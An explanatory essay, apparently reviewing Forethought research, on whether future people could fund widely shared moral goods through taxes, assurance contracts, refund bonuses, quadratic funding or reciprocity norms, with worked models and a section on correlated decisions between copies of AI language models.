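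Measurements are unlikely to settle whether the universe is infinite. Nguyen and Aldred, who take exactly flat space to be infinite, cite a 2011 analysis that put the chance of exact flatness at 98.6% under one set of starting assumptions and 46.2% under another. Aldred considers even these figures contentious.

An infinite universe probably contains exact copies of the galaxy owner, so she can no longer assume that nobody else wants simulations of her. She can still assume that nobody else values her comfort, because each copy cares only about her own. In theory, the argument is therefore strongest for someone whose private aims are selfish, provided that she puts some value on a consensus good in places she will never see. It may not change her behavior much, though. Finnveden suspects that learning how much is at stake in the far future has already made him about as unselfish as an abstract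 argument can.

### Copies of AI systems

Copies of an AI system are the clearest real example of correlated agents, because a developer can run one model many times on almost identical instructions. Nguyen and Aldred imagine three copies of a language model whose prompts differ only in the role each is given. The copies form a circle, and each can help only the next. Their decisions can still be correlated despite the different roles, because all three can see themselves as choosing between keeping something and giving it away.

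In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and tested language models from several developers on it. Some questions had an answer that every decision theorist would accept, and these measured how well a model could reason about the problems. Others covered points on which decision theorists disagree, and these measured the models' attitudes. The attitudes varied widely, and models that reasoned better tended to favour evidential decision theory.

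That result concerned the models of the time, and a model's questionnaire answers may differ from what it does when something is at stake. The result also doesn't measure correlation between models' decisions. Two models might both endorse evidential decision theory and still make different choices, because they hold different beliefs about whether their decisions are linked.

Having a model play against a copy of itself would come closer, but the results would be easy to misread. Suppose a model cooperates in 90% of runs, and chance alone decides which ones. Two copies will then make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is above the 71% that the near-copies needed in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet for anyone who already knows the 90% figure, one copy's choice is no evidence about the other's, so the matches give neither copy a reason to cooperate. An experimenter would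 need to test whether a change in one copy's reasoning predicts a change in the other's, beyond what the model's usual habits would predict.

Even a clear link between copies would be little evidence about agents with different values, since copies have the same training and usually the same aims. It would be evidence about S, but the dispute is over how large T is relative to S. A more useful experiment would train versions of one model to pursue different goals. After allowing for each version's habits, if two versions with different goals made matching choices nearly as often as two with the same goal, that would support Oesterheld, and if the matches mostly disappeared, that would support Buhler and DiGiovanni.

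The result would apply most directly to AI systems on Earth, because Buhler expects agents with a shared history to reason alike. Versions of one model have a common origin, and even models from rival developers learn from much of the same human writing. Testing his claim about aliens would require two minds that developed separately, and all the evidence so far comes from one planet.

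## What would future decision-makers want, and would funding it be good?

The argument for taxing people to fund shared aims depends on the shape of future people's preferences, but not on any link between distant minds. In the main model, people value their idiosyncratic goods and the consensus good linearly. Forethought also tried other preference shapes. In all of them, coordination raised funding for the consensus good or left it unchanged, but spreading power sometimes lowered it.

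### When both goods have diminishing returns

Suppose N people divide a budget equally. Each spends x dollars on her own aims, everyone together spends g on the consensus good, and her satisfaction is

u = √x + k√g,

where k measures how much she cares about the consensus good. An extra dollar adds 1/(2√x) if she spends it on her own aims and k/(2√g) if she gives it to the consensus good.

Someone acting alone gives until these two amounts are equal, which is when g = k²x. For a sole ruler, x is all the other spending, so the ratio of consensus spending to other spending is k². When N people act separately, each stops giving once g reaches k² times her own x. Together they spend Nx on their own aims, so the ratio is only k²/N. Under a levy, each dollar a person pays brings in N dollars, which together add Nk/(2√g) to her satisfaction. People then want the levy to rise until g = N²k²x, which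 makes the ratio k²N.

With k = 0.1, a thousand people and $1 million in total, the results are as follows.

| Who decides | Ratio to other spending | Consensus good's share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand people without coordination | k²/N | 0.001% | $10 |
| A sole ruler | k² | 1% | $9,901 |
| A thousand people with coordination | k²N | 91% | $909,091 |

Unless people have a way to make each other pay, spreading power is much worse for the consensus good than leaving power with one person. The ruler has so much that another dollar spent on herself adds little to her welfare, whereas someone with $1,000 gets about 30 times as much from spending it on themselves. In the linear model, breaking up power did no harm to the consensus good, because neither the ruler nor the uncoordinated crowd gave anything.

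That result is about funding, though, and the ruler's subjects would be worse off than in either of the other worlds. They have nothing to spend on their own aims, and her $9,901 gives each of them a satisfaction of about 10, compared with about 32 in the uncoordinated world and 105 in the coordinated one.

Coordination doesn't have to cover everyone. If people form equal groups of n, and each group taxes its own members but ignores everyone else, the ratio is k²n²/N. This exceeds the ruler's when n is larger than the square root of N, so groups of 32 would be enough among a thousand people, and states of just over 100,000 among ten billion. But separate states still free-ride on each other in this model. If k is 0.001, a hundred states of 100 million people would each spend half their budget on the consensus good, while a single world government would spend 99.99%.

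The advantage of coordination also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If we raise x and g to the power 0.1 instead of taking their square roots, a thousand coordinated people reach a ratio only about 2.2 times the ruler's. With logarithms, they reach the same ratio as the ruler.

### Fixed shares and capped wants

A person whose satisfaction is ln x + k ln g wants a levy to put the same share of her budget towards the consensus good, no matter how many other people it binds. With k = 0.1, that share is about 9%. She would still free-ride if she could, because she cares about the total, which includes other people's contributions.

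Forethought also considers a person who always spends the same fraction of her own resources on the consensus good, whatever its price. In that case, neither coordination nor the distribution of power makes any difference. Such a person might behave as if a selfish part of her and a moral part had bargained over her income. Forethought concedes in a footnote that what she values here is her own spending, so the good is "not really a public good anymore".

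The result changes if the moral part has linear preferences and the selfish part has logarithmic ones. Under the same kind of bargain, a person with 560 units would give about 82% of them, and a person with 15 million would give about 93%.

A sole ruler can even give more than a coordinated public if each person wants only a limited amount for herself. Suppose each person's utility is u = min(1, x) + kg, so that she has no private use for more than one unit. If k is 0.0005 and each of a thousand people has one unit, a levy of all their units buys something worth only 0.5 to each of them, so they give nothing. A ruler with all 1,000 units keeps one for herself and gives the other 999.

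With a million units, however, she gives 999,999 and the public gives 999,000. The gap between them almost disappears when resources are plentiful, and Forethought expects people to be extremely wealthy after superintelligence arrives. In the poorer case, her giving also leaves her subjects worse off, because each gets about 0.5 from what she funds, compared with 1 from a unit of their own.

### How donors respond to price

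Forethought thinks people today mostly behave like the fixed-share giver, since they rarely give much more when they learn that a charity does enormous good per dollar. Experiments on giving offer some support for this. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* describes a test with 21,643 past donors to Freedom from Hunger, a charity that combines small loans with training. Some donors received a story about a woman the charity had helped, while others received the same story with a new final paragraph about scientific evidence that the programme worked.

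The evidence had no overall effect on giving. People who had previously given $100 or more gave about $13 more on average than those in the comparison group, who averaged $92. Smaller donors became slightly less likely to give at all. The researchers suspect that the analytical paragraph distracted them from the emotional appeal.

Other experiments directly change the price of giving. If a sponsor matches every dollar, a donor who pays $50 gets the charity $100, so each dollar the charity receives costs her 50 cents. A fixed-share giver would pay $50 with or without the match. Someone with the square-root preferences above who would give only a little without the match would pay roughly twice as much with it.

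*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combined 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. When giving became cheaper, charities received considerably more, but the amount donors paid themselves barely changed on average. For each 1% rise in the price of giving, that amount fell by roughly 0.09% (an estimated elasticity of −0.09), and the margin of error included zero. But donors tended to pay somewhat more under a match and somewhat less when they got part of their gift back as a rebate.

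Larger discounts don't necessarily work better. Karlan and List's *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* reports an experiment in which letters went to more than 50,000 past donors. Offering a match raised donations, but matches of two or three dollars per dollar given raised no more than a one-dollar match.

Forethought's argument depends on people responding to far larger discounts than these. When ten billion people pay a levy together, each dollar of the consensus good costs a taxpayer a ten-billionth of a dollar, whereas most of the experiments cut the price by half or less. If people ignore the difference between a one-to-one match and a three-to-one match, they might also ignore the difference between three-to-one and ten-billion-to-one.

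However, the way people give may be a poor guide to how they would vote. *Impure Impact Giving* (Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2021) models donors who see their own gift and the match it attracts as different things, partly because giving brings its own satisfaction, or "warm glow". A voter who supports a tax may care much more about what the money achieves. Christiano similarly compares ordinary giving to chipping in for a local park. People want to do their part in something they would like to see, even when they don't care much about the small effect of their own contribution. Their insensitivity to price as donors therefore doesn't show how they would vote on a levy.

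The models also underestimate voluntary giving. The thousand uncoordinated people above gave $10 out of $1 million, whereas donors gave American charities an estimated $617 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Warm glow may be one reason. Another, proposed in Chung's *Differentiated Public Goods* (2024), is that people favour different causes. If one citizen cares most about animals and another about the environment, each funds their own cause because the other won't. In Chung's model, giving falls towards zero as a society grows if the newcomers share existing tastes, but not if they bring new causes.

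This is encouraging for causes with a few devoted supporters, but it doesn't help Forethought's consensus good. People in Chung's model give only to their favourite cause, and a good that everyone values a little may not be anyone's favourite.

### Reasons to expect linear preferences

Forethought gives several reasons to expect linear preferences in the long run. Very rich people will already have satisfied most wants that have diminishing returns, so if they have any linear wants, they will spend nearly all their wealth on those. People with linear preferences may also end up owning more. Suppose someone with linear preferences has a secure claim to a galaxy near Earth, and someone whose satisfaction is the square root of the number of galaxies she owns has a claim to three distant ones, with a 50% chance that aliens already occupy all three. The first person would rather have the risky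 claim, which is worth 1.5 galaxies on average, and the second would rather have the secure one, so they would trade.

Two further reasons concern moral value. First, many people think the value of helping someone here shouldn't depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies. Given some standard technical assumptions, only views on which value rises in proportion to population, at a given level of wellbeing, satisfy this condition. Second, even if the value of the whole universe has diminishing returns, each small addition is worth almost as much as the one before. For example, if satisfaction is the square root of the total and the total is a trillion, a million more units add 0.4999999 and the next million add 0.4999996.

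These moral arguments support spreading power less than they seem to. Suppose people value the consensus good linearly but their own aims have diminishing returns, so that u = √x + kg, where x is what a person spends on herself and g is total spending on the good. With k = 0.001, anyone acting alone spends $250,000 on herself and gives away the rest. If everyone had $1 billion, they would give 99.975% of it without any tax, and a sole ruler would also give nearly everything. Who holds power greatly affects funding only if private aims are linear too, as they would be if people wanted ever more copies of themselves, and neither moral argument gives a reason to expect that.

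They might want them anyway. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that a person could value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. She might also want bigger monuments than her rival's. (A levy that took the same share from both rivals would leave their ranking unchanged, so this last kind of want may be the easiest to tax.)

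Wealth alone doesn't seem to make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence, since today's billionaires are far poorer than people who own galaxies would be. It is also equally consistent with people giving a fixed share of their resources and with people having large private wants. Linear private aims are therefore plausible, but Forethought's case for spreading power relies on an assumption that nobody can yet check.

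### Will people share any moral aims?

A deal also needs something to fund, so people's values must overlap, but only partly. They seem to do so today, since most people value health, wealth and freedom.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this agreement will last. People with very different aims all find health useful, but they may stop agreeing once everyone has plenty of it and technology lets them pursue exactly what they value. Someone who values only pleasure might then want beings in undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values satisfied preferences might find that state nearly worthless because such beings hardly want anything.

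Some of today's moral agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge much more as they do more of it, just as two walkers who set out from the same place are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

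Better arguments from AI advisers would correct factual mistakes but might not lead people to the same moral views. If there are no objective moral facts, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason for people with different starting points to reach exactly the same view. Even two people who both want as much pleasure as possible might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If there are moral facts, people might agree more often, but they might also find the truth alien and have little wish to act on it.

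Most of this pessimism is about reaching a nearly ideal future, whereas a deal over consensus goods can tolerate a lot of disagreement. Each of the million galaxy owners gained a thousandfold from a shared good that she valued a thousandth as much as her own. Suppose the owners disagree about the details of a flourishing civilisation, and the version they settle on is worth only 1% as much to each of them as her own preferred version. Each owner still gains tenfold from the deal, and she would break even if the agreed version were worth only 0.1% as much.

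The owners could also split into camps that each fund their own version. A hundred camps of 10,000 people would also gain tenfold, but a thousand camps of 1,000 would gain nothing. A deal can therefore work even if people's values drift considerably, but not if every small difference in starting point leads to different values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. A majority with common-sense values could keep the Milky Way while a minority of total utilitarians fills other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wants. This works much less well when both sides have linear preferences and want every galaxy. Superficially similar views may also be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two people devoted to different gods may find no act of worship that serves both, though either could trade with an environmentalist.

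Concentrated power would make such trade less likely to help, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral view. Some readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse's drafts thought that even a world dictator would probably discover what is good and pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this, since a ruler might never reflect seriously or might dislike the conclusions. Even so, their arguments raised MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

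### Would the shared goods be worth funding?

A deal that increases funding for goals people share can also fund things that an outside judge would consider bad or worthless. Forethought gives the examples of a coalition that punishes wrongdoers excessively, which it considers worse than nothing, and one that leaves vast regions of space as nature reserves, which it considers worth nothing. It would prefer that people spent the resources on themselves, which it considers slightly good.

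How much this matters depends on whether the bad deals are harmful or just wasteful. Suppose a judge values a galaxy of private simulations at 0.01 and a galaxy of flourishing people at 1. If a deal would replace the simulations with either flourishing or an empty reserve worth 0, she should welcome it when the chance of flourishing is above 1%. If the alternative to flourishing is a galaxy of punishment worth −1, that chance must be above 50.5%. Forethought reasonably expects that coalitions will rarely do great damage, but enough people want wrongdoers to suffer that a constitution might do well to rule out some goods before anyone can vote for them.

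People may also choose a shared good that is narrower than it could be. A person gets the most from the good with the highest number of contributors multiplied by the value she puts on a unit of it. This is why the nationalist preferred to fund his nation with a billion compatriots rather than a global good with ten billion people.

In other cases, people fund narrow goods only because the wider deal isn't available. Christiano imagines rich countries whose citizens care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Acting alone, each country might send abroad 10% of the money it redistributes, although everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. A treaty would help these citizens, but it wouldn't change the nationalist's choice.

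Humanity as a whole may be partial in the same way. If people especially value minds like their own, a worldwide tax might pay for societies of happy humans even if other kinds of mind could enjoy more freedom or joy for the same resources. No human majority would have a reason to object, and those other minds couldn't object because they would never exist.

Whether this is a mistake depends partly on whether there are moral facts. If there are none, and value depends on what each person would want after reflection, then most people should be pleased to see widely valued goods funded. Someone whose values end up far from the majority's has less reason to be pleased. If there are moral facts, Forethought sees some reason for optimism, because many people might put at least a little value on the impartially best use of resources, and small contributions from ten billion people can add up to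 a large amount.

This partly answers MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that the truth might motivate people only weakly. Suppose all ten billion people value a unit spent on the impartially best good a millionth as much as a unit spent on themselves. If they all contribute, each gets 10,000 times the value of what she gives up. But if they value societies of human-like minds a hundred times as much as the best good, each gets a million times what she gives up by funding those societies, so they will vote to fund them instead. In a large group, weak moral motivation is enough to outweigh self-interest, but people may still prefer another shared good to the best one.

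## Can shared goods be funded without compulsion?

Forethought argues for governments that can tax on the grounds that people cannot fund shared goods by agreement alone. Milton Friedman and his son David had an older version of this dispute. Milton reasoned that someone distressed by poverty benefits from its relief, whoever pays. Many people might therefore be willing to give only if everyone else gave too, so he accepted government action against poverty. David argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* that donations can help the poor as well as taxes can, because if nearly everyone wants a hungry man to eat, some kind person will feed him without government involvement.

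This leaves out the problem of scale in Christiano's kingdom, where one kind noble could feed one hungry man but not a million peasants. Christiano concluded that anyone who opposes taxation must either propose another way to fund public goods or accept that people will fund too few of them. He had a low opinion of the proposals available in 2020, the simplest of which is a conditional contract.

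### Signing only if it matters

An assurance contract is a promise to pay that binds only if enough others also sign. Forethought models one with N people, each of whom values a dollar spent on the consensus good at m times a dollar spent on her own goods, where m is less than 1. They all decide simultaneously whether to sign. If at least a share q of them signs, each signatory pays $1 and $qN goes to the consensus good. If fewer sign, nobody pays. As a simplification, payments beyond $qN buy nothing useful.

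When the contract succeeds, everyone gets mqN from the good, but signatories are $1 poorer than people who didn't sign. A person therefore gains by signing only if the contract would have failed without her. She is indifferent when

P(exactly qN − 1 others sign) × (mqN − 1) = P(at least qN others sign).

The left side is her expected gain from causing the contract to succeed, and the right side is her expected loss from paying a dollar when it would have succeeded without her.

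Suppose there are 1,000 people, m is 1% and the contract needs 900 signatures. Success is worth $9 to each person, so a signatory gains $8 after paying $1. The expected gain and loss from signing are equal when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%. A signatory then has a 3.7% chance of being decisive because exactly 899 others sign, for an expected gain of 30 cents, and a 30% chance of paying unnecessarily because at least 900 others sign, for an expected loss of 30 cents. The contract succeeds about 33% of the time. (The paper gives the number of other people as 899 instead of the 999 its definition implies, but its results are correct for 999.) Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, since one signature achieves nothing.

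The same calculation for larger groups, still with a 90% threshold, gives these results:

| Group | m | Signatory's net gain per unit paid | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 1% | 8 | 33% |
| A million galaxy owners | 0.1% | 899 | 81% |
| 100 million people | 0.1% | 89,999 | 99% |
| 100 million people | 0.001% | 899 | 0.11% |

Forethought reports 0.001% for the last case, but solving its equation gives about 0.11%. The contract almost always fails either way, although success would return each signatory 900 times what she paid. The galaxy owners would gain just as much and usually succeed, because there are fewer of them and each is more likely to decide the result. For an even chance of success, a thousand people need a net gain of about $11 per dollar paid, 100 million need about $3,760, and ten billion need about $37,600. In Forethought's main model, ten billion people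 would gain less than a dollar per dollar paid. Each would sign with 80% probability, and the share who sign would practically never reach 90%.

This result is bleaker than it has to be because the model assumes that everyone signs with the same probability. If exactly 900 of the thousand people sign and know it, none of them wants to withdraw, because each is needed, and the other hundred benefit without contributing. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that efficient equilibria of this kind exist when people either provide a good in full or not at all. A designer could aim for one by choosing 900 people by lot and offering them a contract that takes effect only if they all sign.

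### Why unanimous contracts are brittle

Nobody can free-ride on a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, because any refusal cancels it. This also makes the contract fragile, since someone might refuse irrationally, or the designer might have misjudged what that person wants. If each of a thousand people independently has a 99.9% chance of signing, the contract takes effect about 37% of the time, and with a million such people it almost never does.

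The threat to cancel is also hard to believe. Suppose 899 of the 900 people sign. Each would still gain $7.99 if they went ahead, so they have good reason to draw up a new contract without the missing person. Anyone who expects them to do that can safely refuse the original contract. Requiring unanimity works only if the group can commit to cancelling even when its members would gain from going ahead.

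Developers who need to buy every plot on a site face a similar problem when some owners hold out. The economist Alex Tabarrok describes an experiment on one remedy in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026). He and his colleagues promised owners a bonus if they agreed to sell but the deal failed, and found that this reduced the holdout problem.

### Bonuses for a failed attempt

Tabarrok had proposed such bonuses for public goods in 1998, under the name of dominant assurance contracts. If the contract fails, signatories get their money back plus a small payment. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) claims only that the mechanism can produce "some types of public goods" privately.

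Forethought doubts that a bonus paid only if funding fails helps much with moral public goods. People free-ride in the hope that others will fund the good, and the bonus doesn't remove that hope. One refusal would also still cancel a unanimous contract. And if the bonuses were large enough to change many people's minds, the sponsor could spend the money on the good directly.

Forethought gives no figures for this, but they can be calculated from its model. A bonus of 20 cents per dollar pledged raises the thousand people's chance of success from 33% to about 47%, and in the hardest case in the table from 0.11% to about 25%. But the sponsor of that hardest-case contract would expect to pay $13.6 million in bonuses to raise $22 million. If the group kept growing while each person's gain stayed the same, the chance of success would fall towards one in six, and the sponsor would expect to pay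 out as much as the contract raised. By then, people would be signing mainly in the hope that the contract would fail and they would collect the bonus. Somebody also has to provide the bonus money, and in the model nobody values the good enough to do that alone.

The theory behind refund bonuses is more encouraging. In the model tested in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), people always fund the good in equilibrium and never collect a bonus, provided that the bonuses offered don't exceed the good's net value. Tabarrok argues similarly in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* that people keep signing for the bonus until someone pushes the total over the threshold. That reasoning suits campaigns in which people can watch the total and respond, whereas Forethought's signatories choose once, without seeing what others chose.

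Laboratory results support the view that small groups can fund shared goods voluntarily. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put people in groups of ten and gave them two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for each project. A project was worth between 20 and 100 to each person, and about 600 to the whole group on average. A 20% bonus on pledges made in the first minute raised the success rate by more than half compared with campaigns without a bonus. A 10% bonus had a smaller effect. When late pledges also earned the bonus, people rushed to pledge at the end and sometimes misjudged the total.

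Campaigns without bonuses usually failed by a wide margin if they started slowly. Cason and colleagues take this as a sign that many people will contribute if they see others doing so. They cite an analysis of 18 studies that classed 62% of participants in public-goods experiments as conditional cooperators. An early bonus gets those people started. But in a group of ten, one person's pledge might be a tenth of the target and everyone can see the total move, and neither would be true for ten billion taxpayers.

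### Matching funds

In quadratic funding, a central fund tops up donations until a project has received the square of the sum of the square roots of the individual gifts. If a thousand people give $1 each, the project gets 1,000² = $1,000,000, of which the donors paid $1,000. If one person gives $1,000, the project gets only that $1,000. Once all thousand have given a dollar, a donor who adds a cent brings the project about $10, the same thousandfold discount she would get under a levy on a thousand people.

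The fund pays for the discount, supplying 99.9% of the money in this example and 99.9999% if there were a million equal donors. Forethought doesn't see where such a fund would come from without a government that taxes people. Tabarrok likewise says that quadratic funding needs outside money, though he thinks it is good for discovering which public goods people want. Quadratic funding is therefore better suited to deciding how to spend tax revenue than to replacing taxes. Using it that way would still help minorities whose causes a majority vote leaves unfunded.

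### What Saijo and Yamato proved

Economists had designed many schemes that lead people to fund the right amount of a public good once they have joined. Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, asked whether people would join. In their model, each person first decides whether to join, and those who join then run the scheme. People who stay out pay nothing but still enjoy the good.

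One of their examples has two people, here called Ines and Omar. Ines has 3 units of wealth and Omar has 4. If the good is provided at level y, Ines's satisfaction is the wealth she keeps plus 2 ln y, and Omar's is the wealth he keeps plus 3 ln y. The scheme charges participants according to how much they value the good, so Ines pays 2 units if she joins and Omar pays 3 if he does.

| Who joins | Level of the good | Ines's satisfaction | Omar's satisfaction |
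|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 4.22 | 5.83 |
| Only Ines | 2 | 2.39 | 6.08 |
| Only Omar | 3 | 5.20 | 4.30 |

If either Ines or Omar joins, the other does better by staying out. The scheme would work well with both of them in it, but they won't both choose to join.

Saijo and Yamato prove that schemes of this type fail in the same way for any number of people with preferences of this form. In another common form, people value a weighted sum of the logarithms of private spending and the public good. Full participation is then possible but becomes rare as groups grow. The person who would contribute least stays out if private spending gets more than 50% of the weight in a group of two, 2.9% in a group of ten, or about 0.01% in a group of a thousand.

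They extend the result to a much wider class of schemes. Suppose the others pay at least as much in total when a person leaves as when she takes part. By leaving, she saves her contribution and reduces spending on the public good by at most that amount. Anyone who values a private dollar at least as much as a dollar spent on the public good therefore does better by leaving.

An assurance contract escapes this argument, because the others stop paying when a signatory they needed drops out. Saijo and Yamato acknowledge that their result wouldn't hold if a designer could cancel the project unless everyone joined. But the designer would also need the power to stop people from producing the good some other way, which comes close to the compulsion a voluntary scheme was meant to avoid. They leave open what happens when people don't know each other's preferences, and why cooperation emerged in experiments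 where their theory implied none, through spiteful participants who accepted a loss to make free-riders lose too. Their theorems cover only schemes in which people decide once whether to join. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, but thinks one of these might work.

### Ceasing to care

Advanced AI could remove some obstacles to voluntary deals, such as the difficulty of negotiating with millions of people or of making promises that others believe. If it also made people's preferences easy to learn, the designer of a contract that requires unanimous consent could invite exactly the people who would accept, so the contract would no longer fail because someone unexpectedly refused.

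Forethought sees a deeper problem with this hope. Suppose a galaxy owner can rewrite her own values and expects someone to offer the owners a deal she would want to accept. If she first makes herself indifferent to the consensus good, whoever designs the deal will foresee her refusal and leave her out. The others will then fund the good while she fills her galaxy with simulations of herself. By her original values, this is slightly better than taking part, just as cheating on the agreement would be. Every owner has the same reason to do this, and if they all do, there will be no deal.

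The designer could respond by promising in advance to offer the deal to everyone who has ever cared about the good, and to cancel it if any of them refuses. An owner who stopped caring would then end a deal her earlier self wanted, so she would have no reason to change. This requires a reliable record of everyone's past values. It also starts a commitment race, because an owner who changed before the designer made the promise could force the designer to exclude her or have no deal.

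The galaxy owner would gain about a tenth of 1% by giving up something she cares about, and many people would refuse to alter their values for that. An evidential reasoner would also hesitate if her choice were evidence that the other owners would do the same. But the temptation is larger when the gains from cooperation are smaller. In Forethought's main model, escaping the levy while everyone else paid it would raise a person's satisfaction by about half.

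A tax that everyone must pay removes the temptation to stop caring about a shared good, because people who stop caring still owe the money. This also makes the tax unfair to people who never cared about the good. Exempting them would bring the temptation back, unless the government could tell them apart from people who stopped caring to save money.

### Reciprocity

People fund some public goods voluntarily. In *Reciprocity*, Sugden (1984) gives the example of Britain's lifeboats, which depend on donations. He argues that altruism can't explain this, because altruism only turns other people's welfare into another public good.

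Sugden proposed that most people think free-riding is wrong. Under his principle of reciprocity, if everyone else in a group contributes at least a certain amount, and you would want everyone to contribute at least that much, you must too, but you never have to give more than the others. He contrasted this with a stricter rule, often called Kantian, under which you must give whatever you would want everyone to give, even if nobody else gives anything. He thought few people would live by the stricter rule, since it would oblige them to help neighbours who refuse to help them.

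Sugden's principle allows many outcomes. In the earlier example, a thousand people with $1,000 each gave $10 in total without coordination and $909,091 with it. If they all follow the principle, any equal contribution between 1 cent and $909 is an equilibrium. At 1 cent, each would willingly give far more if the others did, but nobody is obliged to go first. This is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. A trusted way of pledging together might be enough, and early refund bonuses may have worked for that reason.

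Reciprocity works less well among people who differ. Sugden shows that voluntary contributions can reach an efficient level only if everyone would choose the same amount for each person to give. Otherwise, those who care most give less than they would like everyone to give, because the others wouldn't match them. Ten billion people in a future world are unlikely to agree on one amount. His theory also concerns goods that benefit contributors personally, such as a union or a local playgroup. A moral public good on a distant planet doesn't benefit anyone personally, so people would have to feel obliged to repay others for funding something they merely approve of.

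Forethought doubts that social pressure can reach enough people. It also worries that norms may settle on arbitrary goals or harsh punishments that are hard to renegotiate.

### What if everybody did that?

The stricter rule may influence people more than Sugden allowed. In 2020 the psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues tested how people judge acts that are harmless alone but harmful if many people do them, such as fishing with a more powerful hook. People judged such an act more harshly when many others also wanted to do it, even if only one person actually did. But the study tested people's judgments, and they might still not contribute to a shared good at their own expense.

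Economists have modelled people who partly follow this rule. In Muñoz Sobrado (2022), in *Taxing Moral Agents*, each person values the public good as

(1 − κ) × the actual amount + κ × the amount if everyone paid what she pays,

where κ runs from 0 for a selfish person to 1 for a fully Kantian one. Unlike an evidential reasoner, she need not believe that her payment tells her anything about what others will pay.

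The galaxy owners would need only a little of this motive to contribute. If everyone gave up a galaxy, each owner would get back 1,000 times what she gave up, so she would give hers if κ were above about 0.1%. In Forethought's main model, each person would get back only twice what they gave up, so κ would have to be above 50%. Norms of this kind could therefore replace a tax where the gains from cooperation are enormous and nearly everyone shares the norms, but probably not where the gains are modest.

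Such norms might also change how people vote on taxes. In Muñoz Sobrado's model with a flat-rate income tax, a higher κ makes people more willing to work and pay, so the best tax rate rises and the government can provide more of the good. In López-Cantor's *Individual Morality and Inequality* (2025), by contrast, moral citizens fund the public good through donations and then vote for lower taxes than selfish citizens would, with all the tax revenue going to redistribution. The poor receive smaller transfers and also feel obliged to donate. In his most cautious simulations, based on income data from 193 countries, morality increased inequality with a probability of 34.3% overall and 54.3% in the most unequal countries.

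In Muñoz Sobrado's model, citizens treat their taxes as a contribution to the good, whereas in López-Cantor's they feel a duty only when they donate. If future people resembled López-Cantor's citizens, a campaign for voluntary giving could weaken support for the tax before anyone knew whether donations would be enough to replace it.
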